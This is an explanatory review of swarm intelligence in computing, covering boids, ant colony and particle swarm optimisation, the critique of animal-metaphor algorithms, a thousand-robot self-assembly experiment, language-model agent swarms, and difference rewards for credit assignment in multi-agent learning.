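# Collective intelligence in multi-agent AI: what swarm principles offer and how well the claims hold up

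## What makes a group of agents a swarm, and what is claimed for it

Swarm intelligence is the ability of a group of simple members, each responding only to what is near it, to do what no member could do or plan alone. The standard natural examples are ant colonies, termite mounds, bird flocks and fish schools. In computing, the term covers search algorithms modelled on ants, groups of cheap robots, some kinds of neural network and, most recently, teams of programs that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agent is anything that perceives part of a situation and acts on it, such as a simulated ant, a robot or one of these programs. An ensemble is a group of agents or units treated as one system.

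Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" in 1989 in their work on cellular robotic systems, which are groups of individually unintelligent robots that cooperate on a group task without a common clock. Four features have been associated with swarms since then. The members are many and simple, and are usually near copies of one another. They interact locally. No central controller directs them. The behaviour of interest appears in the group but not in any single member.

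The name soon spread to work that had little to do with robots. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, recounts that Beni coined it as a "buzz word" and that researchers on social insects and on optimisation then took it over. Şahin worried that "swarm robotics" would be stretched in the same way and proposed five criteria. The robots should be autonomous, and they should be numerous (Şahin thought most people would accept 10 to 20). They should fall into a few groups of identical members, which rules out most robot soccer teams because their players are given individual roles before the match. They should sense and communicate only locally, so a radio channel that reaches every robot may be used to load a program but not to coordinate. Finally, each robot should be relatively incapable of the task on its own, though Şahin set no limit on how complex its hardware or software may be. Şahin meant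 the criteria to measure the degree to which a system counts as swarm robotics, not to serve as a checklist.

### Boids

The standard small example comes from computer animation. In the 1980s an animator who wanted a flock of birds on screen faced the tedious job of scripting every bird's path. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, simulated a single bird instead, made many copies and let them react to one another. Reynolds called the copies boids. Each follows three rules, in this order of priority (the names in brackets are the original ones):

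1. Separation (collision avoidance): steer away from flockmates that are too close.
2. Alignment (velocity matching): match the speed and heading of nearby flockmates.
3. Cohesion (flock centering): steer towards the average position of nearby flockmates.

At every step of the simulation, each rule produces a requested acceleration with a direction and a strength. The boid can only accelerate so much, so it adds up the requests in order of priority until it reaches its limit and ignores the rest. In an emergency, it acts on separation before cohesion. Reynolds had first tried averaging the requests, which works most of the time. But when two rules produce turns in opposite directions to avoid an obstacle, the requests cancel and the boid flies straight into it. A boid treats others as nearby if they are within a sphere around it, and their influence fades with the square of the distance.

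Boids that start close together soon head the same way and turn together. They split up to pass an obstacle, and smaller flocks merge when they meet. No boid leads, and none of the three rules describes a flock's shape or path. This is emergent behaviour, a pattern in the whole group that nobody programmed into any single unit.

Reynolds concluded that motion people recognise as flocking depends on each boid having only a local view. In an earlier version, every boid steered towards the centre of the entire flock, and the members of a widely scattered flock all rushed to the same point at once.

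Boids also show some of the drawbacks. Reynolds's only evidence of success was a rough agreement with zoologists' statistics and the fact that viewers recognised the motion as flocking. Emergent motion was hard to direct, and to move a flock across a scene on cue, the animator had to give every boid the same target, which is a central signal. The computation also scaled badly. Each boid checked every other, so doubling the flock took about four times the work, whereas a real bird seems to spend the same effort in a flock of any size.

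### Goals, policies and orchestrators

Nobody scores a flock of boids, but most uses of swarms in AI add a goal. An ensemble goal is one that people define and score only by the whole group's result. Ants dragging large prey are a natural example. Each ant grips the prey and pulls in its own direction, the pulls add up through the prey, and the only result that counts is whether the prey reaches the nest. The ants are interchangeable units because they follow the same rule, so any one can replace another. Units in a neural network are interchangeable in this sense when they share the same parameters, the numbers that training sets. The ants follow a local rule, which uses only what an ant can sense nearby. Ants also coordinate through traces they leave in a shared environment, such as scent trails, and biologists call this stigmergy.

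Reynolds wrote the boids' rules by hand, but many newer systems learn theirs. A learned rule is called a policy, a function, often a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. If one policy controls a whole group at once, the number of joint actions grows rapidly with the size of the group. Ten robots with five possible actions each have 5^10 joint actions, almost ten million, and each additional robot multiplies that number by five. Cui, Tahir and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common solution. The designer assumes that the agents are alike, trains a single policy and runs a copy of it in each agent, so the group can grow to sizes that nobody planned for. They also point out that the common benchmarks stopped at about ten agents, which is few for a swarm.

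A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop in which it reads, reasons, uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and looks at the results. Providers measure and bill its use in tokens, the units of text (often a short word or a piece of one) that a model reads and writes. When several agents work together, one often serves as an orchestrator that divides the work, assigns the pieces to the others and combines their results.

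### Why engineers wanted swarms

The most systematic early case for copying insects came from factory software. Parunak (1997), in *Go to the Ant*, objected to a habit among designers of multi-agent systems, who gave each agent human-like reasoning about how to coordinate and so brought back the complexity that agents were supposed to remove. From ants, termites, wasps, flocks and wolf packs Parunak drew seven principles:

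1. Let each agent stand for a thing, such as a machine or a part, rather than a function such as scheduling.
2. Keep agents small: a small share of the system, with a short memory and a short range of sensing.
3. Avoid any single point of control or failure.
4. Keep the agents diverse, yet compatible enough to work together.
5. Build in something that flows and fades, as scent evaporates or money circulates, so that agents have a gradient to follow.
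6. Give agents ways to store and share what they learn.
7. Plan while acting, since a daily factory schedule is usually obsolete within an hour.

The second principle includes forgetting, which one of Parunak's own systems, CASCADE, implements in a conveyor network where every segment is an agent. A segment with too many parts pushes some to a neighbour, with a probability that rises each time the neighbour requests parts and falls each time it receives them, so old information about which segments need parts is gradually lost.

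The fourth principle seems to conflict with interchangeable units. Parunak answers that ants are alike in what they eat and smell but stand in different places, and these different positions let a colony search a wide area. A group of identical agents that all look at the same thing gains nothing from its size.

One argument for swarms is that a hundred agents with ten behaviours each require only 1,000 pieces of programming but can combine in 10^100 ways. Nearly all of those combinations could be useless, however, and the argument gives no method for finding the good ones. The natural examples rest on simulations that Parunak calls suggestive rather than conclusive. The paper cites industrial systems in pilot or regular use, but gives no measured comparison with a central scheduler. Parunak describes the benefits as "conditional, not absolute", and accepts that a central optimiser can do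 better in a stable environment. The swarm's claimed advantage is in changing conditions.

Ha and Tang (2021), in *Collective Intelligence for Deep Learning*, made a related argument about neural networks by comparing how people build them to how people build bridges. The Roman bridge at Alcántara has stood since 106 AD because it does not respond to anything. Army ants make a bridge out of their own bodies and reshape it as conditions change. In Ha and Tang's account, deep networks are like the Roman bridge. Many take a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order, and if that arrangement changes, they perform poorly until someone retrains them or rearranges the data by hand. Changing a few pixels of a video game, too slightly for a person to notice, could defeat a program that had played better than humans. Ha and Tang hoped that networks made of many identical modules that interact locally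 would be more robust and adaptable.

The comparison with bridges is an analogy, and it overstates the contrast. Ha and Tang note that convolutional networks, long the standard tool for images, already apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture. Large language models have also weakened the complaint since 2021, because they accept text of widely varying length and take on new tasks from written instructions without retraining. Whether a collective design adapts better than a single strong model is still an open question that needs an experiment.

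### Three claims and a fair test of each

The promises made for swarms come down to flexibility, generalisation and resource use.

Flexibility means that the group copes when members join, leave or change places. (Şahin splits this into robustness and scalability, and uses "flexibility" for the ability to take on different tasks.) To test the group fairly, experimenters add, remove or rearrange members of the finished system without retraining it, and report how far performance falls as more members are removed. Some drop is normal, and Şahin's definition of robustness allows for it, so the size of the drop matters. The baseline needs equal spare capacity. A hundred small robots that lose ten still have ninety, so comparing them with one large robot that has no backup proves little. The choice of which members to remove also matters, because random removal will usually miss a single critical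 member.

Generalisation means that the group handles cases it was not built for. To test this, the experimenter has to choose the unfamiliar cases in advance, keep them out of training, and give a conventional single system the same data and the same amount of tuning. If a modular controller trains on many robot bodies and a single network trains on one, the modular controller will probably do better on a new body, but this may be due to its more varied training. Training both systems on the same bodies removes that doubt, and cutting the messages between modules shows whether their interaction contributes anything.

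Better resource use means getting the same result with less computation, money or time, though one of these can fall while another rises. If a job splits cleanly into five parts, five agents finish it in a fifth of the time but use as much computation as one agent, plus whatever coordination requires. A fair comparison therefore gives the ensemble and the single agent the same total computation and lets the single agent use it sensibly, for instance by making several attempts and picking the best. Money must be counted separately because tokens from a small model cost less than tokens from a large one.

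Whether two systems achieve "the same result" also depends on the measure. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates agents working through a network of steps in which some steps unlock others, and rates each run by both the share of steps finished and the highest value among them. An ensemble could lead on the first measure and gain little on the second. The meaning of a result can also depend on the baseline. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), from the coding company Cursor, reports that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost when swarms of agents built the database program SQLite from scratch. This comparison of an old swarm with a new one is good evidence that organisation matters, but it doesn't show whether either swarm beats a single agent on the same budget.

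The right baseline for a swarm of language-model agents is sometimes a much simpler program. In *LLM-Powered Swarms*, Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025) rebuilt boids, a classical flocking simulation, with OpenAI's Swarm, a framework for coordinating language-model agents through written prompts. The language-model version took roughly 300 times as much computation time as the classical one. Faster models will shrink that figure, but flocking needs only a little arithmetic per boid, and a language model uses far more computation than that.

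### Which systems are swarms

The table shows the degree to which four kinds of system have each of the four marks. In an ant algorithm, simulated ants search for good routes by marking the ones they try. In a modular neural controller, copies of one small network each control a part of a body, such as a joint.

| Mark | Ant algorithm | Robot swarm | Modular neural controller | Language-model team with an orchestrator |
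|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many simple, interchangeable units | Yes | Yes, in a few identical groups | Identical, but often few | Powerful units, often with separate roles |
| Local interaction | Mostly, through trails | Yes | Yes, in designs that pass messages only between neighbours | Partly: each works on its piece, but may read shared files or messages |
| No central controller | Mostly: no ant gives orders, but one program keeps the trail record | Yes | Yes in use, no in training | No |
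| Behaviour emerges in the whole | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: the orchestrator plans the division of work |

The last column describes much of what companies and researchers now sell or study as swarms. In Chai's "standard swarm", a coordinator starts a new agent whenever a working one runs out of steps it can take. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a feature of its Antigravity coding tool, runs named agents that split a task, work in parallel and post to a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. Casadei (2023), in *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, sorts groups by what holds them together, defining a swarm as a collective of largely similar members and an organisation as a group with structure and roles. Google's message board somewhat resembles an ant trail, but its named agents and verifier make the product closer to an organisation.

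*Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) uses the word differently, treating the pooling of independent estimates as the core of swarm intelligence. Boids would not meet that definition, since they make no estimates and do not act independently. The paper finds that information systems research on groups of language models mostly concerns delegation and coordination rather than pooling estimates.

Şahin's criterion only requires a unit to be incapable relative to its task, so a strong model could qualify if the job is too large for one agent. An orchestrator is a harder obstacle to calling a team a swarm. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) introduces SwarmBench, which tests whether coordination emerges without an orchestrator among language-model agents that have only a local view and minimal local communication. Teams that keep an orchestrator bring back the central agent that Parunak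 warned against, which is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. A test of such a team's flexibility that removes only workers omits the loss most likely to stop the team, which is the loss of the orchestrator.

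## Coordination by local rules and traces in a shared environment

Boids react to one another directly, but an ant can coordinate with ants it never meets. An ant that has found food lays scent on the ground as it walks home. Other ants that come across the scent tend to follow it, and if they find food too, they add their own. The ground now holds the colony's information about where the food is. Coordination through traces left in the environment is called stigmergy, a word the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined in 1959 in his work on how termites build.

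Trails also help a colony choose between paths. Ants on a shorter path make round trips faster, so scent builds up faster there and draws more ants, which add more scent. Trails that ants stop using fade as the scent evaporates. The colony can end up on the shorter path although no ant has compared the paths.

### Ant colony optimisation

Marco Dorigo turned this behaviour into a search algorithm, ant colony optimisation, in 1992. It suits problems where a solution is a string of choices, such as the order in which a van visits forty towns. A program creates a batch of simulated ants, and each ant builds a complete solution one choice at a time. The program also keeps a number for every option, the trail, which stands in for scent. Each round has three steps:

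1. Each ant picks an option at random, with a probability proportional to trail^α × desirability^β. (To get the probability itself, the program divides this product by the sum of the products for all the options open to the ant.)
2. Every trail loses a fixed share of its value, which is the evaporation.
3. Each ant adds to the trail on every option it used, usually by 1 divided by the length of its whole route, so better routes get more.

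Desirability is a value the ant can judge locally, typically 1 divided by the distance to the next town. The exponents α and β set the weights of the trail and the desirability, respectively. If β is 0, the ant chooses by the trail alone.

Suppose two paths, of lengths 1 and 2, join a nest to some food. Ten ants set out each round, both trails start at 1, the ants choose by trail alone (α = 1, β = 0), and half of every trail evaporates each round. In the first round the trails are equal, so on average five ants take each path. Both trails evaporate to 0.5, then the five ants on the short path add 1 each and the five on the long path add 0.5 each, which leaves trails of 5.5 and 3.0. In the second round an ant takes the short path with probability 5.5 / 8.5, or about 65%. The table shows these averages for four rounds.

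| Round | Expected share on the short path | Short trail after the round | Long trail after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 65% | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 74% | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 80% | 14.0 | 2.5 |

Each ant knows only the length of the path it walked. If the ants could see the lengths before choosing (β = 1), two thirds of them would take the short path in the first round.

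Evaporation gradually removes the influence of early choices. Without it, the share in round four would be 74% instead of 80%, and the trails would grow without limit. After a few hundred rounds, ten more ants would barely change the proportions, even if the short path had closed or a better one had opened. When half of the trail evaporates each round, the trail on a short path that all ten ants use levels off at 20, and an abandoned trail halves every round.

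The method can still settle on the longer path. If α is 2, ants choose paths in proportion to the square of trail strength. When the short path's trail is r times as strong as the long path's, the ratio of ants on the short path to ants on the long one is r². Ants on the short path leave twice as much pheromone, so the ratio of new deposits is 2r², which exceeds r only if r is above one half. Once the short path's trail is less than half as strong as the long path's, the average round makes it relatively weaker.

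Chance can cause lock-in at the start. If nine of the ten ants take the long path in the first round, the short and long trails become 1.5 and 5.0, and the expected share on the short path drops to 8% and then to 5%. A start at least this unlucky happens in about one run in a hundred. With only three ants, a start bad enough to cause lock-in happens in one run in eight, so a larger colony is safer. Evaporation makes lock-in more likely at this stage because it keeps erasing the trail that few ants use. Designers can lower α or set a minimum strength for every trail so that no option disappears, as Thomas Stützle and Holger Hoos did in their Max–Min Ant System.

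### Particle swarm optimisation

Particle swarm optimisation, which James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced in 1995, is for problems whose solutions are lists of numbers, such as the settings of a machine. Each particle is one candidate solution, with a position x and a velocity v. It stores the best position it has visited, p, and receives the best position its neighbours have found, l. At each step the particle computes a new velocity, v′ = ωv + φ₁a(p − x) + φ₂b(l − x), and moves to x + v′. The inertia weight ω sets how much of the old velocity it keeps, φ₁ and φ₂ set how strongly the two best positions attract it, and a and b are random numbers drawn anew at each step for each coordinate. Suppose a particle is at 10 with velocity −1, its own best position is 8 and its neighbours' best is 4. If ω is 0.7, φ₁ and φ₂ are both 1.5 and both random numbers are 0.5, the new velocity is −0.7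 − 1.5 − 4.5 = −6.7. The particle moves to 3.3, slightly past its neighbours' best, and so tests a new position. *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms* (Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle, 2022) explains that the choice of neighbours determines how local the method is. Information about a good position spreads slowly if each particle has two neighbours in a ring, but reaches the whole swarm at once if all particles are neighbours.

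### Old methods under new animal names

The success of these methods led to many imitations. By 2013 researchers had published search methods modelled on bees, fireflies, termites, frogs, drops of water and jazz musicians. Sörensen (2013), in *Metaheuristics*, objected that most of these metaheuristics, or general recipes for building search algorithms, offered little more than a new vocabulary for existing ideas. Sörensen's main example was harmony search, the method based on jazz, which calls a solution a "harmony", the value of one variable a "note", and the current set of solutions the "harmony memory". Dennis Weyland had argued in 2010 that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies, which date from the early 1970s and work by keeping a set of solutions, combining and randomly changing them, and retaining the best. When Sörensen wrote two years later, Google Scholar results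 for "harmony search" had nonetheless grown from about 500 to almost 3,000.

Sörensen also objected on grounds of performance. Sörensen and a colleague had reviewed methods for designing water networks, including genetic algorithms and a hybrid of particle swarms and harmony search. The original studies reported excellent results, but on only three or four very small networks. None of the methods beat a simple procedure that can be explained in a paragraph. Sörensen accepted that ant colony optimisation had added new ideas, though its terminology made it harder for other researchers to follow.

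Camacho-Villalón and colleagues did the same kind of analysis on six algorithms that together had nearly 28,000 citations. They rewrote each one in ordinary mathematical terms and compared its parts with older methods. They found that the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly and bat algorithms use ideas from particle swarm optimisation, that the antlion algorithm uses ideas from evolution strategies, and that none of the six contains a new idea. One of the three authors is Dorigo, who invented ant colony optimisation.

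Geem, who created harmony search, had already replied to Weyland in *Survival of the Fittest Algorithm or the Novelest Algorithm?* (2010), arguing that harmony search and evolution strategies each have unique features and that an algorithm survives because of its performance, not its novelty. The claim about unique features is weak, because Sörensen quotes Geem as having looked for the relevant form of evolution strategies on Wikipedia without finding it.

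There is now a large test of the second claim. In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024) ran 294 implementations on 24 standard test functions, each with 2, 5, 10 and 20 variables, for a total of about 1.4 million runs. Some of the metaphor-based methods beat several established ones. Others did worse than random search, in some cases probably because of faulty code. A conventional evolution strategy performed best overall. Cuckoo search did especially well, although earlier work had shown that it was an existing evolution strategy described in different words. A method can therefore be useful without being new, and Vermetten and colleagues think it counterproductive to dismiss one because of how its inventors present it. Their results support Geem on performance, but not the claim that the animals supplied new ideas.

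New algorithms of this kind have continued to appear, and *Beyond metaphors* (Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo, 2026) puts their number at more than 500. An open letter signed by over 90 researchers had asked journal editors to stop accepting such papers, with little effect. *Beyond metaphors* proposes that software should assemble and tune search methods from known components, and it cites early successes in which language models wrote the algorithms. The dispute also bears on the agent teams described below, because several of them borrow the vocabulary of scent trails. Only a comparison with and without a trail can show whether it improves the result.

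### A thousand robots

In an ant algorithm, one program holds all the trails in memory, but robots on a table have no such record unless they build one themselves. *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm* (Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal, 2014) showed how to do this with 1,024 Kilobots. A Kilobot is about 3 cm wide and moves on vibrating legs. It exchanges infrared messages with robots within about 10 cm and can estimate a sender's distance but not its direction.

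Every robot runs the same program and carries a picture of the target shape. The experimenters place four "seed" robots next to the crowd to mark where the shape should begin, and the others act on these rules:

1. Gradient: a chosen seed robot broadcasts 0, and every other robot broadcasts a number one higher than the lowest it hears. The number tells a robot roughly how many steps away the seed is.
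2. Edge-following: robots on the outer rim, where the numbers are highest, set off first. They crawl around the edge of the crowd and keep a fixed distance from it.
3. Localisation: a robot that comes near others already in place works out its own coordinates from its distances to them.
4. Stopping: once inside the shape, a robot halts when it is about to leave it again, or when it is next to a stopped robot whose number is as high as its own or higher.

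The Kilobots fill the shape in layers, and each robot that stops becomes a landmark for the ones behind it. This resembles stigmergy, with the parked robots as both the trace and the environment. The robots formed a star and the letter K without further instruction, although the shapes were somewhat warped. Each shape took about 12 hours, or around 40 seconds per robot, because Kilobots are slow and many have to travel around the same edge. The robots coped with occasional breakdowns, but serious failures are a separate problem.

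The finished shape is not emergent in the strict sense, because every robot stores a picture of it, but nobody programmed which robot goes where. The experiment showed that so many simple robots could do the job at all. Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal did not set out to show that they could do it faster than robots under a central planner.

### Language-model agents as ants and boids

A language-model agent that replaced an ant or a Kilobot would have to make better decisions to justify its much higher cost. Tests so far differ in how much of the swarm the model controls.

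Rahman and colleagues used a language model to apply all of the boid rules. They ran this version and an ordinary code version for 30 trials each from the same starting positions, with 3 boids and 5 time steps per trial. In the language-model version, each boid sent OpenAI's GPT three prompts per step, one for each rule, for a total of 1,350 prompts. The trials took 1,054 seconds in all, against 3.5 seconds for ordinary code, or about 300 times as long. (The times they list per trial would make it nearer 600.) The language-model version also flocked worse, with lower scores on cohesion and separation, and its results varied more from trial to trial. This was a very small test of flocking, because the response time of each prompt ruled out a larger one.

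Rahman and colleagues' ant test looks better for the language model. Ants chose between a short and a long path for 18 iterations, again over 30 trials. The model took the short path 52% of the time in the early phase, 87% in the middle and 100% at the end, while the classical algorithm took it 61%, 72% and 73% of the time. The language-model version also scored better on all four of their measures.

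The prompt explains much of this. It told the model which phase the run was in and instructed it to split its choices roughly 50/50 in the early phase, start considering the trails in the middle, and concentrate on the better path in the late phase. One of the four measures scored how closely a run followed this pattern. With an earlier prompt that gave only basic facts about the paths, the model did not explore at all. The people who wrote the prompt had therefore worked out for the ants when to stop exploring.

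The classical version also caught up with little extra computing time. It reached about 98% by iteration 200, and all 30 trials took 10.25 seconds at 500 iterations, compared with 10.02 seconds at 18. The language-model version took 1,618 seconds for 18 iterations. Its agents each handled a step of the algorithm instead of acting as individual ants. One chose the path, a second updated the trail, and a third carried out the evaporation, which is a single multiplication.

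*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* introduces SwarmBench, a fairer test of language models as swarm members because each agent decides for itself. The paper tested 13 models on five tasks: cornering a faster prey, switching a signal in unison, carrying food to a nest, flocking, and pushing a large object to a goal. The agents moved on a grid, saw only the 5 × 5 block of squares around them, and by default remembered only their last five views. They could send short, anonymous messages to nearby agents. Each model played each task five times, without training or examples.

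No model was best at every task. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini did well at pursuit and foraging, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in synchronisation. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero at pushing an irregularly shaped object. Some groups jammed together in narrow spaces. Others lost the nest's location once it no longer appeared in the five views they kept in memory.

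Sixteen agents did better than eight at pushing a simpler, square object, but foraging got worse as the group grew, probably because the agents got in each other's way. Widening the agents' view from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 squares generally helped, but going to 7 × 7 added little and made pushing slightly worse.

The findings on communication matter more for the swarm idea. In several tasks, the messages an agent received predicted its next move better than what it saw did. But the content of the messages was only weakly related to whether the group succeeded. The way agents moved and pushed together predicted success much better.

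These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The comparison also covers only language models, so it does not show how well a few hand-written rules would have done on the same grid.

### Scent trails for language-model agents

*SwarmSys* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a trail to exam questions, research reports and scientific programming. Its agents, which all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, take one of three roles. Explorers split a problem into parts, workers solve the parts, and validators check the results. The system keeps a profile of each agent (its abilities, workload and record) and of each subtask. It turns these profiles into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and tends to give a subtask to an agent whose embedding is close to the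 subtask's. Agents try other matches about 15% of the time at first, and up to 35% of the time if they have been doing badly. When a validator accepts a contribution, the system updates the profiles so that similar matches become more likely, which is the equivalent of depositing scent. An unused match becomes less likely only because others get stronger, since nothing in the system evaporates as scent does.

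With eight agents, SwarmSys averaged 65.8% accuracy on three sets of exam questions. GPT-4o answering directly got 42.4%, GPTSwarm, an earlier multi-agent system, got 58.4%, and the newer GPT-5 alone got 68.7%. Li, Liu and colleagues describe the gain over GPTSwarm as 12.5% in accuracy and 10.8% in coverage of the required knowledge, but the differences between their reported scores are 7.4 and 6.5 percentage points. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, 14 agents solved 12.5% of the main problems, against 10.0% for a single GPT-4o that revised its own answers. On research reports, the swarm scored 42.5, against 48.8 for DeepResearchAgent, a system built for that work. None of these comparisons held total computation equal, so some of the gain may come from more attempts and more checking.

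Li, Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system, which is more informative about the trail. On the mathematics exam, eight agents with no roles and random assignments got 42.9%, slightly less than the 46.3% of a single direct call to GPT-4o. Adding roles raised this to 58.2%, and adding the profiles and matching raised it to 76.2%. Going from 4 agents to 32 raised accuracy only from 74.3% to 76.5%, so the organisation of the agents mattered much more than their number. The test does not separate the reinforcement from the rest of the matching, so it can't show how much the trail itself contributes.

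Like an ant colony, SwarmSys is also prone to the lock-in described above. In a sample of 15 failures, Li, Liu and colleagues attributed about a fifth to over-strengthening an early path and another sixth to a validator settling on one answer too soon. Real evaporation might be worth trying to reduce this. The system is also less leaderless than its description suggests, because the prompt fixes the order of speaking (explorer, then workers, then validator) and a debate ends only when the validator announces the answer.

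Robots can use trails more literally. *LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model to an existing ant-inspired program in which robots search an arena for objects and carry them to a central zone. A robot that finds a rich patch may record its location on a server in the zone, where other robots can read these markers, which fade with time. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, chooses a robot's next action only after the robot delivers an object, returns empty-handed, or searches for 60 seconds without success. Its short list of options includes returning to the last good spot, following a marker, and searching somewhere new. Ordinary code handles the driving and sensing.

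The team simulated 4 to 10 robots in arenas of three sizes, with objects in clusters, in patches of uneven size, or scattered at random. They ran ten 20-minute trials of each of the 36 combinations. The baseline was the original program, with seven settings tuned by a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates. The language-model version collected more objects in 33 of the 36 combinations, and 70% more on average. It collected 142% more with clustered objects, 49% more with uneven patches, and 19% more with random scatter, where there is little for a trail to lead to. It collected slightly fewer in the other three combinations, all with random scatter in the largest arena.

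The baseline was weaker than it could have been because Li, Gutierrez and colleagues tuned it for only one combination (6 robots, the middle-sized arena, uneven patches) and then tested it on all 36. They estimate that tuning it for each combination would have taken about 21,600 hours, and they claim that avoiding this work is the language model's practical advantage. The limited tuning cannot explain all of the difference in performance, because the language model also outperformed the baseline in the combination for which the baseline was tuned.

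A more serious difference between the two programs is that only the new one lets a robot that comes back empty-handed return to the last place where it found something. Some of the gain may therefore come from this extra option and not from having the model choose. Testing a fixed rule with the same options would settle this, and such a rule would also avoid the average wait of 6.6 seconds for each of the model's answers.

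## From one goal for the whole to a reward for each member

An ant colony and a crowd of Kilobots work because evolution or a programmer has already found a local rule that adds up to something useful. A designer who has only the goal must turn a score for the whole group into a signal that each member can act on. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call this an inverse problem, since economists and biologists usually start from how the members behave and work out what the whole will do. Their examples include power grids, communication satellites and planetary exploration vehicles, which people might score on the quality of the data they collect.

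Wolpert and Tumer wanted the members to find their own rules by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy to increase that reward. A single learner controlling every member would have far too many combinations of actions to consider, so each member gets its own learner. The designer must then decide how much of the group's result to attribute to each member, which is called the credit assignment problem.

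### Three signals for one job

Suppose three agents choose among three tasks. Task A is worth 10, task B is worth 6 and task C is worth 4, and the group earns each value once, however many agents work on the task. Two agents are on A and one is on B, so the group scores 16. It would score 20 if one of the agents on A moved to C. Whether an agent moves depends on its reward:

| Signal | Reward for each agent on A now | Reward for one that moves to C | Does moving pay? |
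|---|---|---|---|
| Shared group score | 16 | 20 | Yes |
| Private score (agents on a task split its value equally) | 5 | 4 | No |
| Difference reward | 0 | 4 | Yes |

The difference reward for agent *i* is D_i = G(all) − G(all without i), where G is the group's score. If either agent on A disappeared, the other would still earn the 10, so each gets 16 − 16 = 0. An agent that moves to C gets 20 − 16 = 4, the amount it adds to the group's score. Wolpert and Tumer named this kind of reward the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born.

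Wolpert and Tumer set two requirements for a member's reward. A change that raises the member's reward must also raise the group's score, or members will work against each other. The reward must also depend mostly on the member's own actions, or the member cannot learn from it.

Splitting the value of each task equally breaks the requirement that members and group gain together. The two agents on A each get 5, and neither will give that up for 4, so the group stays at 16.

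The shared score never has this problem, but in a large group it gives a member very little information about its own choices. Suppose a hundred other agents work elsewhere, and their combined score typically varies by about 50 from round to round. An agent that moves from A to C adds only 4 to the total, which is hard to detect against that variation. Averaging over many rounds helps, but the uncertainty of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the agent needs more than 150 rounds to bring the uncertainty down to 4. A shared score also rewards members who do nothing. Cui and colleagues describe the resulting "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent does the work and the policies of the others stay poor.

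The difference reward does well on both counts. G(all without *i*) does not depend on what agent *i* does, so when the agent changes its action, its reward and the group's score change by the same amount. The subtraction also removes the contribution of the hundred agents elsewhere, which is the same with or without agent *i*. However, the agents' difference rewards need not add up to the group's earnings. In the starting position, the three rewards are 0, 0 and 6, while the group earns 16.

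### Traffic jams and crowded bars

Wolpert and Tumer report successes with learning agents in packet routing and in variants of the "El Farol" bar problem, both of which are difficult because of crowding.

In Braess's paradox, adding capacity to a network makes everyone slower. For example, 4,000 packets of data might cross a network by two routes, each with one link that always takes 45 milliseconds and one whose delay in milliseconds is the number of packets on it divided by 100. With 2,000 packets on each route, the trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 milliseconds. An engineer then adds an instant connection between the middles of the two routes, so that a packet can use both variable links and avoid both fixed ones. A variable link never takes more than 40 milliseconds, so a router that sends each packet the quickest way will always choose the variable links. All 4,000 packets end up on both, and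 the trip now takes 80 milliseconds. Wolpert and Tumer list this paradox among the failures that good reward functions should prevent.

Suppose the group's score is the negative of the total delay. Removing one packet from a link that carries 4,000 saves that packet's own 40 milliseconds and saves each of the other 3,999 a hundredth of a millisecond, which adds up to about another 40. The difference reward therefore penalizes a packet by about 80 for taking the crowded link and by 45 for taking the fixed one. Packets switch to the fixed links until each variable link carries about 2,250, and the average trip falls to just under 65 milliseconds.

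In the bar problem, devised by the economist W. Brian Arthur, a hundred people decide separately whether to go to a bar on the same night, and they enjoy it only if no more than 60 go. Let the group's score G be the number of people who have a good evening. If 61 go, G is 0, but without any one of them it would be 60, so each visitor's difference reward is −60. All 61 get this strong signal, and if they all act on it, the bar is empty the next week. If 70 go, everyone's difference reward is 0, because removing one person leaves 69, which is still too many. A group score that falls gradually with crowding avoids this problem, so the designer has to choose G carefully.

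Wolpert and Tumer say their successes came from "artificial domains", in a field that was still very young. Such problems are also an easy case for the difference reward, because a short formula gives the group's score with or without any member.

### When two agents move at once

The guarantee that a member's gain is also the group's gain holds only while the other members stay where they are. In the example with three tasks, both agents on A get 0, and either could get 4 by moving to C alone. If both move at once, nobody does A, and the group's score falls from 16 to 10. If one moves first, the score rises to 20 and the other has no reason to follow.

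Randomness recovers only part of the gain. If each agent on A moves with probability *q*, the expected score is 16 + 8q − 14q². Its maximum, at *q* = 2/7, is about 17.1, a little over a quarter of the way from 16 to 20.

Identical language-model agents have the same difficulty. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose between two services, A and B, each with a limit on how many jobs it could complete. Nine agents with one decision left received the same prompt and could not see each other's choices. At best, they could complete eight jobs, six at A and two at B. In one version, an earlier report had listed A as having no capacity, but the agents also saw a record that A had just completed a job. When all nine responded by choosing A, they completed at most six jobs. If each had chosen A at random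 with a probability of 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 on average. Better information about the services could not produce the best result, because that required identical agents to act differently.

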